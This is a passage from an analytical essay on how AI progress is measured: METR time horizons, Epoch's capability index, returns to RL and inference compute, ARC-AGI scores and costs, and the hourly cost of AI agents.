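The intervals on Epoch's capability scale depend on its link function, which relates a model's capability to its expected benchmark score. Epoch assumes that this function has the same logistic shape for every benchmark, apart from being shifted and stretched. Without that assumption, one can still rank the models but can't measure the gaps between them. This is a harder problem than the arbitrary units, since Celsius also has arbitrary units and is still a proper interval scale. Lewis thinks that swapping one plausible link function for another would barely change the broad trend. He worries more that a change in the benchmarks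 can look like a change in the pace of AI, because designers write new benchmarks to separate current models.

Whether AI progress appears to have accelerated may depend on the measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and have focused their RL training. It found no acceleration on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, though WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Lewis suggests that a shared measurement artefact could explain why growth in both the ECI and METR's time horizons sped up in 2024.

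A newer claim depends even more on equal intervals. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's November 2026 finding that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR measured this on Anthropic's own version of the ECI and described it as two years of historical progress in one. The comparison holds only if a point near the top of the index represents as much progress as a point lower down. The confidence interval accounts for noise in the two slopes but does not include uncertainty about the scale.

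### How METR builds a time horizon

METR starts from human work. It first estimates how long an expert takes over each task, then has an AI agent attempt the tasks, and then fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's success from the length of the task, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. In symbols,

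p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the human time, h the horizon and b the steepness. The odds of failure are (t/h)^b, so they are even when t = h.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of roughly 0.6, which means that doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. Raising an agent's success rate from 50% to 80% cuts its failure odds from 1:1 to 1:4, which requires halving the task length about 2.3 times, to a fifth of the original. This agrees with *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which finds that measured 80% horizons are a quarter to a sixth as long as 50% horizons. A horizon means little if the time a task takes humans only weakly predicts whether a model will succeed, so METR leaves a benchmark out of its main analysis if, for more than half of the models, doubling the task length multiplies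 the failure odds by less than 1.28.

The formula has the same form as the ECI's, but uses the logarithm of the horizon instead of capability and the logarithm of human time instead of difficulty. This shared form resolves most of the apparent conflict between the two charts. The horizon rose 61-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which is 5.9 doublings, so each doubling corresponded to about 4 points on the ECI. Lewis calls the two graphs essentially the same picture with a transformed vertical axis.

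Minutes have a true zero, but treating them as amounts of capability gives odd results. METR estimates time horizons of about 5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Lewis points out that, measured in minutes, this one upgrade was a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

Even on a logarithmic scale, equal increases in time horizon may not reflect equal increases in task difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Their curve of difficulty against log human time is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. About 3.1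 of the 5.9 doublings in time horizon between GPT-4 and GPT-5 fall in the flat stretch, so the growth in horizons over that period probably overstates how much harder the newly solved tasks were.

### From small gains per step to long tasks

If long tasks are chains of short steps, diminishing gains in accuracy on each step can still produce large gains in the length of task a model can complete. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues on this basis that short-task benchmarks give a false impression of slowing progress. It assumes that a model gets each step right with the same probability p, independently of the other steps, and that one uncorrected error makes the whole task fail.

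1. The chance of completing H steps is p^H.
2. At the horizon this equals one half: p^H = 0.5.
3. Taking logarithms gives H·ln(p) = ln(0.5).
4. So H = ln(0.5)/ln(p).

When p is close to 1, H is approximately 0.69 divided by the error rate, 1 − p.

| Step accuracy | Error rate | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 7 |
| 99% | 1% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 6,931 |

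Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point but makes the horizon ten times as long. For the horizon to double every seven months, the error rate must halve over the same period. On an accuracy chart, this looks like a curve flattening out just below 100%.

The formula does not specify how much compute is needed to halve the error rate. Suppose step errors fell in proportion to the reducible loss in pretraining. On the published Chinchilla fit, each halving would then take 88 times the compute, and a 61-fold longer horizon would take about 300 billion times the compute. If effective compute grew twelvefold a year, it would have risen only about 400-fold between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Either errors on METR's tasks fell far faster than reducible loss, or the tasks do not behave like chains of independent steps.

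Sinha and colleagues tested the chain directly with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned whole numbers from −99 to 99 to common five-letter words. On every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and all but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. A constant per-step accuracy of 95.5% would give a horizon of 15 turns, so its per-step accuracy must have dropped well below its starting level.

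Larger models lasted for more turns, and the benefit of size did not appear to diminish. However, the researchers chose not to fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes per family.

To find out why accuracy dropped, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. When the record had no errors, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, apparently because the text had grown long. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model that sees its own mistakes becomes more likely to make new ones. Models with more than 200 billion parameters largely overcame the problem of length but not self-conditioning. Qwen3 models trained with RL to reason before answering did not show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer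 was wrong.

In a final test, each model had to add up as many numbers as it could in a single turn while staying at least 80% accurate. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Large models that answered without reasoning could not exceed six steps. If accuracy per step were constant within a turn, GPT-5's would be about 99.99% and Claude 4 Sonnet's about 99.95%. Hardly any short benchmark could detect that difference, so these results support the claim that short tests can hide large gains. They are weaker evidence about real work, where an agent can often notice and repair an error. Sinha and colleagues accept that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for success on long real-world tasks.

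### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

Ord applied similar reasoning to METR's data in his half-life model, which he summarized in the Tremlett and Ord discussion. The model assumes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task, so its success rate falls exponentially with task length. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. The model also predicts that the 50% horizon is 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon, somewhat less than the four to six times that METR measured.

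By February 2026 Ord had changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k).

S is the chance of success at length t, and λ sets the overall timescale. The failure rate is constant if k = 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for humans. Newer models had better values of λ but similar values of k. The next table applies the three values of k to workers with the same 50% horizon.

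| Task length | Constant rate (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | Humans (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |

A falling failure rate predicts more success on very long tasks than a constant rate does, and less on short ones. For an agent with a ten-hour horizon, a constant rate implies 99% success on tasks of about nine minutes, while a falling rate with k = 0.6 implies 99% success only on tasks of about half a minute. METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, but Ord reports that its 99% horizons are 20 times as long. He concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain, even though much useful work requires that level of reliability.

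The revision can itself be challenged, because METR's curve compares different tasks of different lengths and does not follow an agent through one task. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves of this kind cannot show that failure rates fall within a task. For example, suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes and half have one of 1,000 minutes. The success rate drops from 100% to 75% over the first 10 minutes, mostly because agents fail at tasks with the short half-life, then takes until about minute 1,000 to reach 25%. The combined failure rate falls steeply even though the rate for each kind of task is constant.

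Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative. If every task has its own constant failure rate, two attempts at a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one attempt at a two-hour task. Zhao found no model whose 95% interval indicated a falling rate. For five leading models in METR's first data release, both attempts succeeded often enough to suggest a rising rate. In the second release, the same pattern appeared for nine of ten leading models, but for none of them when he used only tasks that METR had timed with human workers.

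The mathematical objection is sound and undercuts Hamilton's inference, though not his description of the overall curve. Zhao's evidence for rising rates deserves less weight because it comes from a single-author preprint in which AI tools did much of the derivation, and it depends on assumptions that the data cannot verify. A rising rate could also mean only that a task's difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time it takes a human.

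### How much weight horizons can bear

Critics of the time horizon can accept this mathematics and still object that fast growth in a measure proves nothing by itself. With the same step accuracies, one could choose the shape of the curve by reporting H, its square or its logarithm. Defenders must argue that task length matters in its own right and that METR measures it well.

Long tasks are scarce. The tasks METR first used to measure time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report*. *How to game the METR plot* counts only six tasks between two and four hours, most of them cybersecurity contests, and points out that a developer could raise its models' measured horizons by training on such contests. By May 2026, METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had. More tasks would help, but the LessWrong post *We're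 actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours and easily cost more than a million dollars.

The human times are also uncertain. METR sets a task's length to the average time of successful human attempts, or to an estimate if nobody succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) measures how this uncertainty affects the results. Counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The doubling time could also change if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, but this possible bias remains untested.

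Changing the 50% success threshold also shifts the level of the curve far more than its trend. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found doubling times of 204 days at 80% success and 207 days at 50%, but had too little data to measure horizons at 95%. The level matters for judging what an agent can do unsupervised, but is mostly irrelevant to whether progress is slowing.

A more serious doubt is whether the trend holds for other kinds of work. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that software scores every task automatically, that no task involves other agents, and that few tasks limit resources or punish mistakes. He also calls the human sample exceedingly small and biased. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) reports that the length of tasks AI completed with 80% success inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than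 extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. If that gap persists, the doubling time describes tidy software tasks better than it describes research.

METR has started to widen its tests. In November 2026 it published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that they are "getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

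### Is any scale the natural one?

A few abilities have a natural scale. In chess, ability is nearly the same as the chance of winning, and statisticians can define playing strength so that doubling it doubles a player's odds against any opponent. Lewis argues that this does not carry over to mathematics questions, because doing well on them is only a proxy for being good at mathematics. Thermodynamics made the spacing of degrees of temperature more than a convention, and he leaves open whether some future theory will do the same for intelligence.

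Log-horizons and the ECI are convenient for forecasting because they rise steadily, but a straight line does not justify choosing a measure. The toy table shows how easily a change of scale can produce one. Economic value might be a better standard. Valuing tasks at a worker's hourly wage makes a task twice as long worth twice as much, but Ben West called this an implausible simplification in the Tremlett and Ord thread.

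Of the capability measures, the time horizon has the best claim to being more than a convenient scale, because lengths of work can be added. Two one-hour jobs done in sequence make a two-hour job. If difficulty added up in the same way, doubling the horizon would mean that an agent could sustain a chain of similar work twice as long at the same reliability. That would justify treating minutes as a ratio scale for this ability, though not for intelligence in general.

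Present evidence does not establish that long tasks are just longer series of similar, independent steps. Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes suggests that longer tasks also differ in kind from shorter ones, and self-conditioning makes later steps depend on earlier ones. To separate these effects, Zhao proposes running agents repeatedly on the same task cut off at several lengths, and planting errors along the way to see whether the agents recover.

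## Returns to reinforcement learning and to inference compute

Besides scaling pretraining, developers of reasoning models such as o1 could scale RL compute and the inference compute used for longer reasoning. These two are linked because RL makes long reasoning worthwhile. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord describes an early reasoning model that RL improved modestly at a fixed length of reasoning, and much more by letting it make good use of reasoning about 30 times as long. He estimates that RL of this kind added about 1% to the cost of training, but the longer reasoning multiplies the cost of every answer by about 30.

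The cost of training can be spread over more users, but the cost of inference recurs with every answer. This recurring cost helps explain why OpenAI's o1 charts of September 2024 set off the criticism of logarithmic x-axes, although pretraining had shown diminishing returns for years.

### Repeated sampling as a baseline

OpenAI had published too little for Ord to tell whether o1 did better than brute force, so in his Forethought essay he compared OpenAI's charts with an experiment that deliberately used brute force. In that experiment, reported in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues had language models attempt the same problem many times, each time from scratch. They measured coverage, the share of problems solved in at least one attempt.

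On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real faults in software projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of problems with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system of the time solved 43%. Pythia-160M, which has only 160 million parameters, solved 0.27% of problems on the MATH benchmark with one attempt each and 57% with 10,000. But no Pythia model solved any problem from CodeContests, a set of programming contest problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

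For most models and tasks, coverage c roughly followed

c = exp(a·k^b),

where k is the number of attempts and a and b are negative constants. Over the middle of its range, this curve is close to a straight line on a log-x chart, and a little probability shows where the line comes from. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For a hard problem, that chance climbs from 20% to 80% when k rises only sevenfold. A whole benchmark climbs more slowly because some of its problems take ten attempts and others ten thousand. If the difficulties are spread evenly over several powers of ten, each tenfold increase in attempts brings the same number of further problems within reach. The slope therefore depends on the mix of problems in the benchmark as well as on the method.

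Coverage is useful only if something can pick out the right answer. Unit tests can do this for code and proof checkers for formal proofs. For ordinary mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues tried majority votes and reward models (networks that score answers). Increasing Llama-3-8B-Instruct's attempts on MATH from 100 to 10,000 raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.4%, but accuracy with the selection method that improved most rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. OpenAI found a similar gap with a version of o1 trained further for programming contests. At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, 50 submissions chosen at random would have earned 156 points, 50 chosen carefully earned 213, and 10,000 earned 362.

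Ord made an educated guess that o1 did better than brute force, and OpenAI's results support it. On the AIME, a majority vote over 64 attempts raised the score of GPT-4o, an earlier model without long reasoning, from 9% to 13%, while o1 scored 74% with a single attempt. If that attempt was about 30 times as long as an ordinary answer, as in Ord's example, it used fewer tokens than GPT-4o's 64 attempts combined. But majority voting is a weak form of brute force, because it misses correct answers that appear only rarely.

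### What progress would look like on a log-x chart

Ord also proposed a test for whether a new system is more than an old one given more compute. He gives little weight to a curve that has only shifted left, so that every score takes less compute by the same factor. He would be more impressed by a higher plateau, such as 80% where earlier methods levelled off at 40%, or by a steeper slope. In game-playing programs, alpha-beta pruning halves the exponent in the amount of computation needed to search ahead, which would double the slope on a log-x chart. Ord's example of a steep slope in AI research is a METR chart on which human experts gain more from extra time than any of the language models do.

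Ord's test undervalues shifts to the left. Brown and colleagues found that the coverage curves of models from one family had similar slopes and differed mainly in horizontal position. By Ord's standard, moving from a small Llama model to a large one would not be great progress, yet a weak model may need thousands of attempts to match one attempt by a strong one. A shift to the left also raises the score at any fixed budget on the sloping part of the curve. The test is better at showing whether the next gain will take a smaller multiple of the compute used for the last one, which is the question behind the log-x criticism.

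### The o3 result and its price

OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, became the best-known case. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of grid puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. People find them easy, but GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5% in 2024. In December 2024, a preview version of o3 scored 75.7% on 100 unpublished puzzles with six attempts at each and 87.5% with 1,024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The model was much better than GPT-4o even with six attempts, and the further gain came from repeated sampling, since both runs used about 56,000 tokens per attempt. That gain of about 12 points took 172 times the compute, or about 5 points per tenfold increase.

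ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, argued that o3 was not just brute force, because no amount of extra compute would have got GPT-4 to these scores. Ord was more cautious, because OpenAI had never shown o1 and o3 at the same inference cost, so nobody outside the company could compare them directly. When he connected the data points, o3 seemed to be on a better curve than o1, but he considered this weak evidence.

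OpenAI did not disclose what the runs cost. ARC Prize estimated the cost by multiplying the number of tokens by a comparable model's price per token, and later changed that price twice.

| Date of the estimate | Price per million tokens | Cost per task, 75.7% run | Cost per task, 87.5% run |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $60 | $20 | $3,400 |
| March 2025, o1-pro's price | $600 | $200 | $34,000 |
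| December 2025, o3-pro's price | $80 | $26 | $4,560 |

The price of $60 per million tokens follows from the launch figures in Willison (2024), *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, which records a cost of $6,677 and 111 million tokens for 400 public puzzles. The tenfold rise in the cost estimate in spring 2025 made headlines, including Sherwood News' *OpenAI's record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle*, but ARC Prize reversed most of it in December. The number of tokens stayed the same throughout, so the estimates differed only in the price per token.

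### A forecast of years

In January 2025 Ord used the original price to forecast when such scores would become affordable. The high-compute run cost about $3,000 per puzzle, and he estimated that an untrained person would solve one for $3 (ARC Prize says about $5). Epoch's estimate of a threefold yearly gain from algorithms, combined with hardware that became 1.4 times cheaper each year, implies that costs fall about fourfold a year, which would close the thousandfold gap in five years (4^5 = 1,024). Allowing for uncertainty, Ord guessed that AI systems would beat 88% at human cost in less than six years, but he insisted that it would take years. In his view, o3 had shown roughly what AI would be able to do at that cost in 2030.

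In early 2026, little more than a year after the o3 run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at $0.52 per task, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. That is nearly 9,000 times cheaper than ARC Prize's latest price for the o3 run and about 6,500 times cheaper than its original price. Much of the fall in cost had happened by November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% for $0.49 and the preview of Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 87.5% for an assumed $44, according to the forum post *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025).

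Ord's upper limit of six years held, but the price fell much faster on this benchmark than he expected. He had applied to inference a rate that Epoch had estimated for training, and had warned that it might not carry over. Logarithmic returns help explain how the price could fall so fast. If gaining another 12 points requires 172 times the inference compute, a new model that scores 12 points higher with the same compute reaches that score with 1/172 of the compute the old model would need. A given improvement in the model replaces more inference compute when the curve is flatter.

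The log-x criticism still mostly holds after this outcome. Raising a single model's score through more reasoning is still expensive, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes scores as typically levelling off as reasoning time increases. Gemini's 98% is a single data point, which is not enough to tell whether the slope became steeper or the whole curve moved left. The price per task also leaves out what Google spent on training. If heavier training made the answers cheap, developers replaced one growing input with another, and total compute may not have fallen.

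### How much was tuning to the benchmark?

Training on this type of puzzle probably explains part of the gain. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training set. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model, and The Decoder reports that it scored only 41% and 53% at its low and medium settings. The gap does not isolate the effect of that training, because the preview also had at least six attempts at each puzzle. But it suggests that the preview's score overstated o3's ability, which would make the progress from o3 to later models larger than the raw scores indicate, unless those models were also trained on such puzzles.

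ARC-AGI-2 uses new puzzles, so it gives some check on whether earlier gains came from memorised answers. When ARC Prize (2025) launched it in March 2025, public reasoning systems scored in single digits, although at least two people had solved each task within two attempts. *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports that about a year later Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 77.1% at $0.96 per task, up from 31.1% for its predecessor. Memorised answers to the old puzzles could not produce this gain, but practice on similar grids could, since both versions use the same format.

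Some systems went further and tailored their software to the benchmark. The company Poetiq reported a score of 75% on ARC-AGI-2 by wrapping GPT-5.2 in its own prompts and code. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports one observer's objection that this method is specific to ARC-AGI and might not transfer to real work. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 1,455 teams in the 2025 competition scored 24% with a compute budget of $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents per task.

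ARC-AGI-3 changed the format to interactive games whose rules and goals the player must discover, and costs were no longer low. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 69.2% on ARC-AGI-2, but its successor Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% on the new games and cost more than $10,000 to run on 55 of them, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did far better. The costs per game below assume that ARC Prize still used 55 games.

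| System | Benchmark | Score | Cost per task or game |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | ARC-AGI-1 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 98% | $0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | ARC-AGI-2 | 77.1% | $0.96 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | ARC-AGI-3 | 1.5% | over $180 |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% | about $475 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter | ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | about $340 |

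A harness is the software that links a model to a task. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. Another harness, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its score in the standard harness at maximum effort. Once the model could keep its reasoning between moves, extra effort added little. No increase in inference compute in the standard harness had produced such a large gain, so a chart of score against compute for that harness alone would have missed this lower-effort way to reach a higher score.

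### RL compute against inference compute

Ord's criticism of RL is separate from the ARC-AGI forecast and does not depend on the price of inference. In October 2025 he compared the slopes of the two o1 panels:

1. Each horizontal axis appears to cover about two tenfold steps, or a factor of 100.
2. On the inference panel, AIME accuracy rises from about 20% to 80%, which is 30 points per tenfold step.
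3. On the RL panel, it rises from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points per step, which Ord rounds to half the slope.
4. At half the slope, the same gain takes twice as many tenfold steps.
5. Going from 20% to 80% therefore takes 100 times the inference compute or 10,000 times the RL compute.

Matching the gain from a given multiple of inference compute generally takes the square of that multiple in RL compute, so ten times the RL compute gives about the same gain as three times the inference compute. The figure of 10,000 is sensitive to the rounding, since with 16.5 points per step instead of 15, the same gain takes about 4,300 times the RL compute.

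Ord checked the rule against later models. A chart from OpenAI's o3 launch shows accuracy on another version of the AIME rising from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in training compute, or 15.5 points per increase. OpenAI did not label the type of compute, but Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* infers that it must be RL. If it included pretraining, the weakest o1 on the chart, with 10,000 times less compute than o3, could hardly have scored about 25%. The rule also predicts that o1 would need about three times as many tokens to match o3, which had ten times its RL compute, and this matches OpenAI's comparison. On tests of programming and science, o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5. This would fit the rule if GPT-5 had ten times o3's RL compute, but OpenAI has not disclosed that figure, so the comparison does not test the rule.

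Ord then extended the rule to pretraining. He cites estimates that a hundredfold increase in training compute, roughly one GPT generation, improves capability as much as a thousandfold increase in inference compute. Squaring that gives a millionfold increase in RL compute for one generation of progress. He links this to how little the model learns from each attempt in RL. Pretraining gives feedback on every token, while RL may give feedback only once on an answer thousands of tokens long.

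Scaling up RL was still an efficient use of compute at first because RL started from such a small amount. The table shows how a tenfold increase in RL compute changes total training compute, with pretraining compute fixed at 1.

| RL compute before | Total before | Total after ten times the RL | Rise in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.1 times |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 2 | 11 | 5.5 times |
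| 10 | 11 | 101 | 9.2 times |

A developer in the first row pays 10% more for training and gets a gain that would otherwise require tripling the cost of every answer. This advantage disappears by the third row. A chart shown at the July 2025 launch of xAI's Grok 4 suggested that the model's RL compute had already caught up with its pretraining compute, and Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to the same point. Epoch had noted before Grok 4's release that once RL compute reaches this level, it can grow no faster than total training compute.

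### How firm is the 10,000-fold figure?

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord estimated slopes from a few points on charts whose axes have no numbers. It adds that OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while RL was a tiny part of the training budget, and that better algorithms and training problems have probably steepened the slope since. Epoch agrees with Ord that extra inference often helps more than extra RL on tasks a model can already solve. But it points out that RL also lets a model do tasks it could not do before with any amount of inference, and it expects the price of a given capability to keep falling.

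OpenAI did not specify how long o1's answers were at each point on the RL panel. If they grew longer as training went on, some of the gain on that panel came from inference, and RL at a fixed length of reasoning scales even worse than Ord calculated. But if users can afford the longer answers, they care about the combined gain from RL and inference.

The best public evidence on RL scaling comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on it. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, after holding back 1,000 of them for testing. Every 100 training steps they had the model answer each test problem 16 times. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the average success rate R:

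R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

C is RL compute and R₀ is the starting success rate. A is the ceiling, B sets the curve's steepness, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain. These are almost exactly the features in Ord's test. A higher A raises the plateau, a higher B makes the slope steeper, and a lower C_mid shifts the curve to the left.

Their own training recipe, ScaleRL, combines existing techniques. In its largest run, they fitted an S-curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it correctly predicted the next 50,000, with a ceiling of 0.645. A power law fitted to the same data put the ceiling at 1.0, which would have meant eventually solving every problem. When they left out more of the early data, the power law's ceiling fell to 0.74, while the S-curve's remained stable. The rising part of an RL curve can therefore give a badly wrong idea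 of where the curve will end, and so can the straight lines on OpenAI's charts.

The slopes measured in Khatri's 16,000-hour experiments support Epoch's view. The slope parameter B was 2.01 for ScaleRL and 1.77 for a version with an older training objective. By the formula, going from 20% to 80% of the eventual gain takes 16^(1/B) times the compute, which is only four to five times as much at these values. Ord's 10,000-fold rule corresponds to a B of about 0.3 on a curve that runs from 0 to 1. The two are not directly comparable, because Khatri and colleagues used a much smaller model and measured progress towards a ceiling well below 100%, on problems like those in training. Still, the results rule out a single slope for all RL.

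The ceilings give Ord some support, because more compute with the same model, problems and recipe soon stops helping. Many design choices changed only how fast a run approached its ceiling, but others raised the ceiling. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the baseline's ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, though it made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the rest of ScaleRL was used. Allowing 32,000 tokens of output instead of 14,000 slowed training at first but led to a higher ceiling. A larger model, Meta's Llama-4 Scout, also had a higher ceiling, and it overtook the smaller model with a sixth of the smaller model's RL compute. So RL scales much better when the developer also increases pretraining and allows longer reasoning, and a comparison that varies only RL understates what it can add.

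### Does RL raise the ceiling or only find it faster?

Ord's plateau test can also compare a model after RL with brute force on the same model before RL. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, after training a Qwen and a Gemma model on 48,000 mathematics problems. RL usually raised the success rate on a single attempt but often lowered coverage at 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. In those cases, the original model would solve more problems than the trained one, given enough attempts and a perfect checker. But on BoxNet, a task that the original Qwen model rarely solved, RL raised Qwen's success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

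Cheng and colleagues traced the pattern to a drop in the average number of distinct strategies the Qwen model used per question, from 3.24 before RL to 2.66 after. Favoring strategies that usually work helps when the model has one attempt, but it can lose a rare strategy that a hard problem needs. Nearly 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in the original model's 16 answers to the same question. This is weak evidence of new abilities, because the original model might have found the strategy with a few more attempts.

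Pretraining seems to be better at widening the range of problems a model can solve. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) trained chess models on human play and then improved them with RL. Longer pretraining consistently raised coverage, the share of problems the models solved in at least one of many attempts. This fits the higher ceiling that Khatri and colleagues found for their larger model.

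RL still has no dependable scaling law. Cheng and colleagues derived both a straight line on a log-x chart and an S-curve as local approximations to the same learning process, and found that the accuracy of each in predicting later training depended on the training problems and the test. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the best model size, batch size and learning rate follow power laws in training compute, but it studies RL outside language modelling. The lower coverage that Cheng and colleagues measured matters most where a checker can test a thousand attempts, as in programming and formal proof. For most other questions, a user has no way to find the one right answer among a thousand, so the gain on a single attempt matters more.

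## Whether AI agents are getting dearer relative to human labour

Inference costs recur on every task, so an agent that needs more and more computation for its best results could match a skilled worker and still be too expensive to use. In December 2025, Ord asked in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* whether this was happening alongside METR's trend of lengthening time horizons. He wrote that over the seven years of that trend, the number of parameters in models had grown 4,000-fold and the number of tokens they generate per task had grown about 100,000-fold. Efficiency gains had offset some of this growth, but he did not know how much.

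Agents can cost more per task without becoming worse value, because the tasks have become longer too. Ord therefore looks at hourly cost, which is the cost of running a model on a task at its 50% time horizon, divided by the hours the task takes a skilled human. If a model has a two-hour horizon and a two-hour task costs $20 to run, its hourly cost is $10, however long the model itself takes.

Hourly cost rises only if the cost of a task at the horizon grows faster than the horizon. If both double every seven months, the hourly cost stays flat. If the horizon still doubles every seven months but the task cost doubles every five, the hourly cost rises by about 60% a year. If the task cost doubles every nine months instead, the hourly cost falls by almost a quarter a year.

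### Ord's reading of METR's cost chart

METR's total spending on each model cannot answer the question. METR wants the best result a model can achieve, so it lets the agent run until performance stops improving, and sometimes far beyond that. Ord instead used a chart that METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5. It plots the time horizon each agent reaches against the money spent on tokens, with both axes logarithmic. The human line rises evenly, since an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much in wages as a one-hour task. Each agent's curve climbs steeply and then flattens. Ord added three things to the chart:

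- **Lines of constant hourly cost.** All points with the same ratio of cost to horizon lie on a straight line with slope 1. Cheaper rates lie further to the left.
- **The sweet spot.** This is where the cheapest such line just touches a model's curve, so it marks the lowest hourly cost the model achieves.
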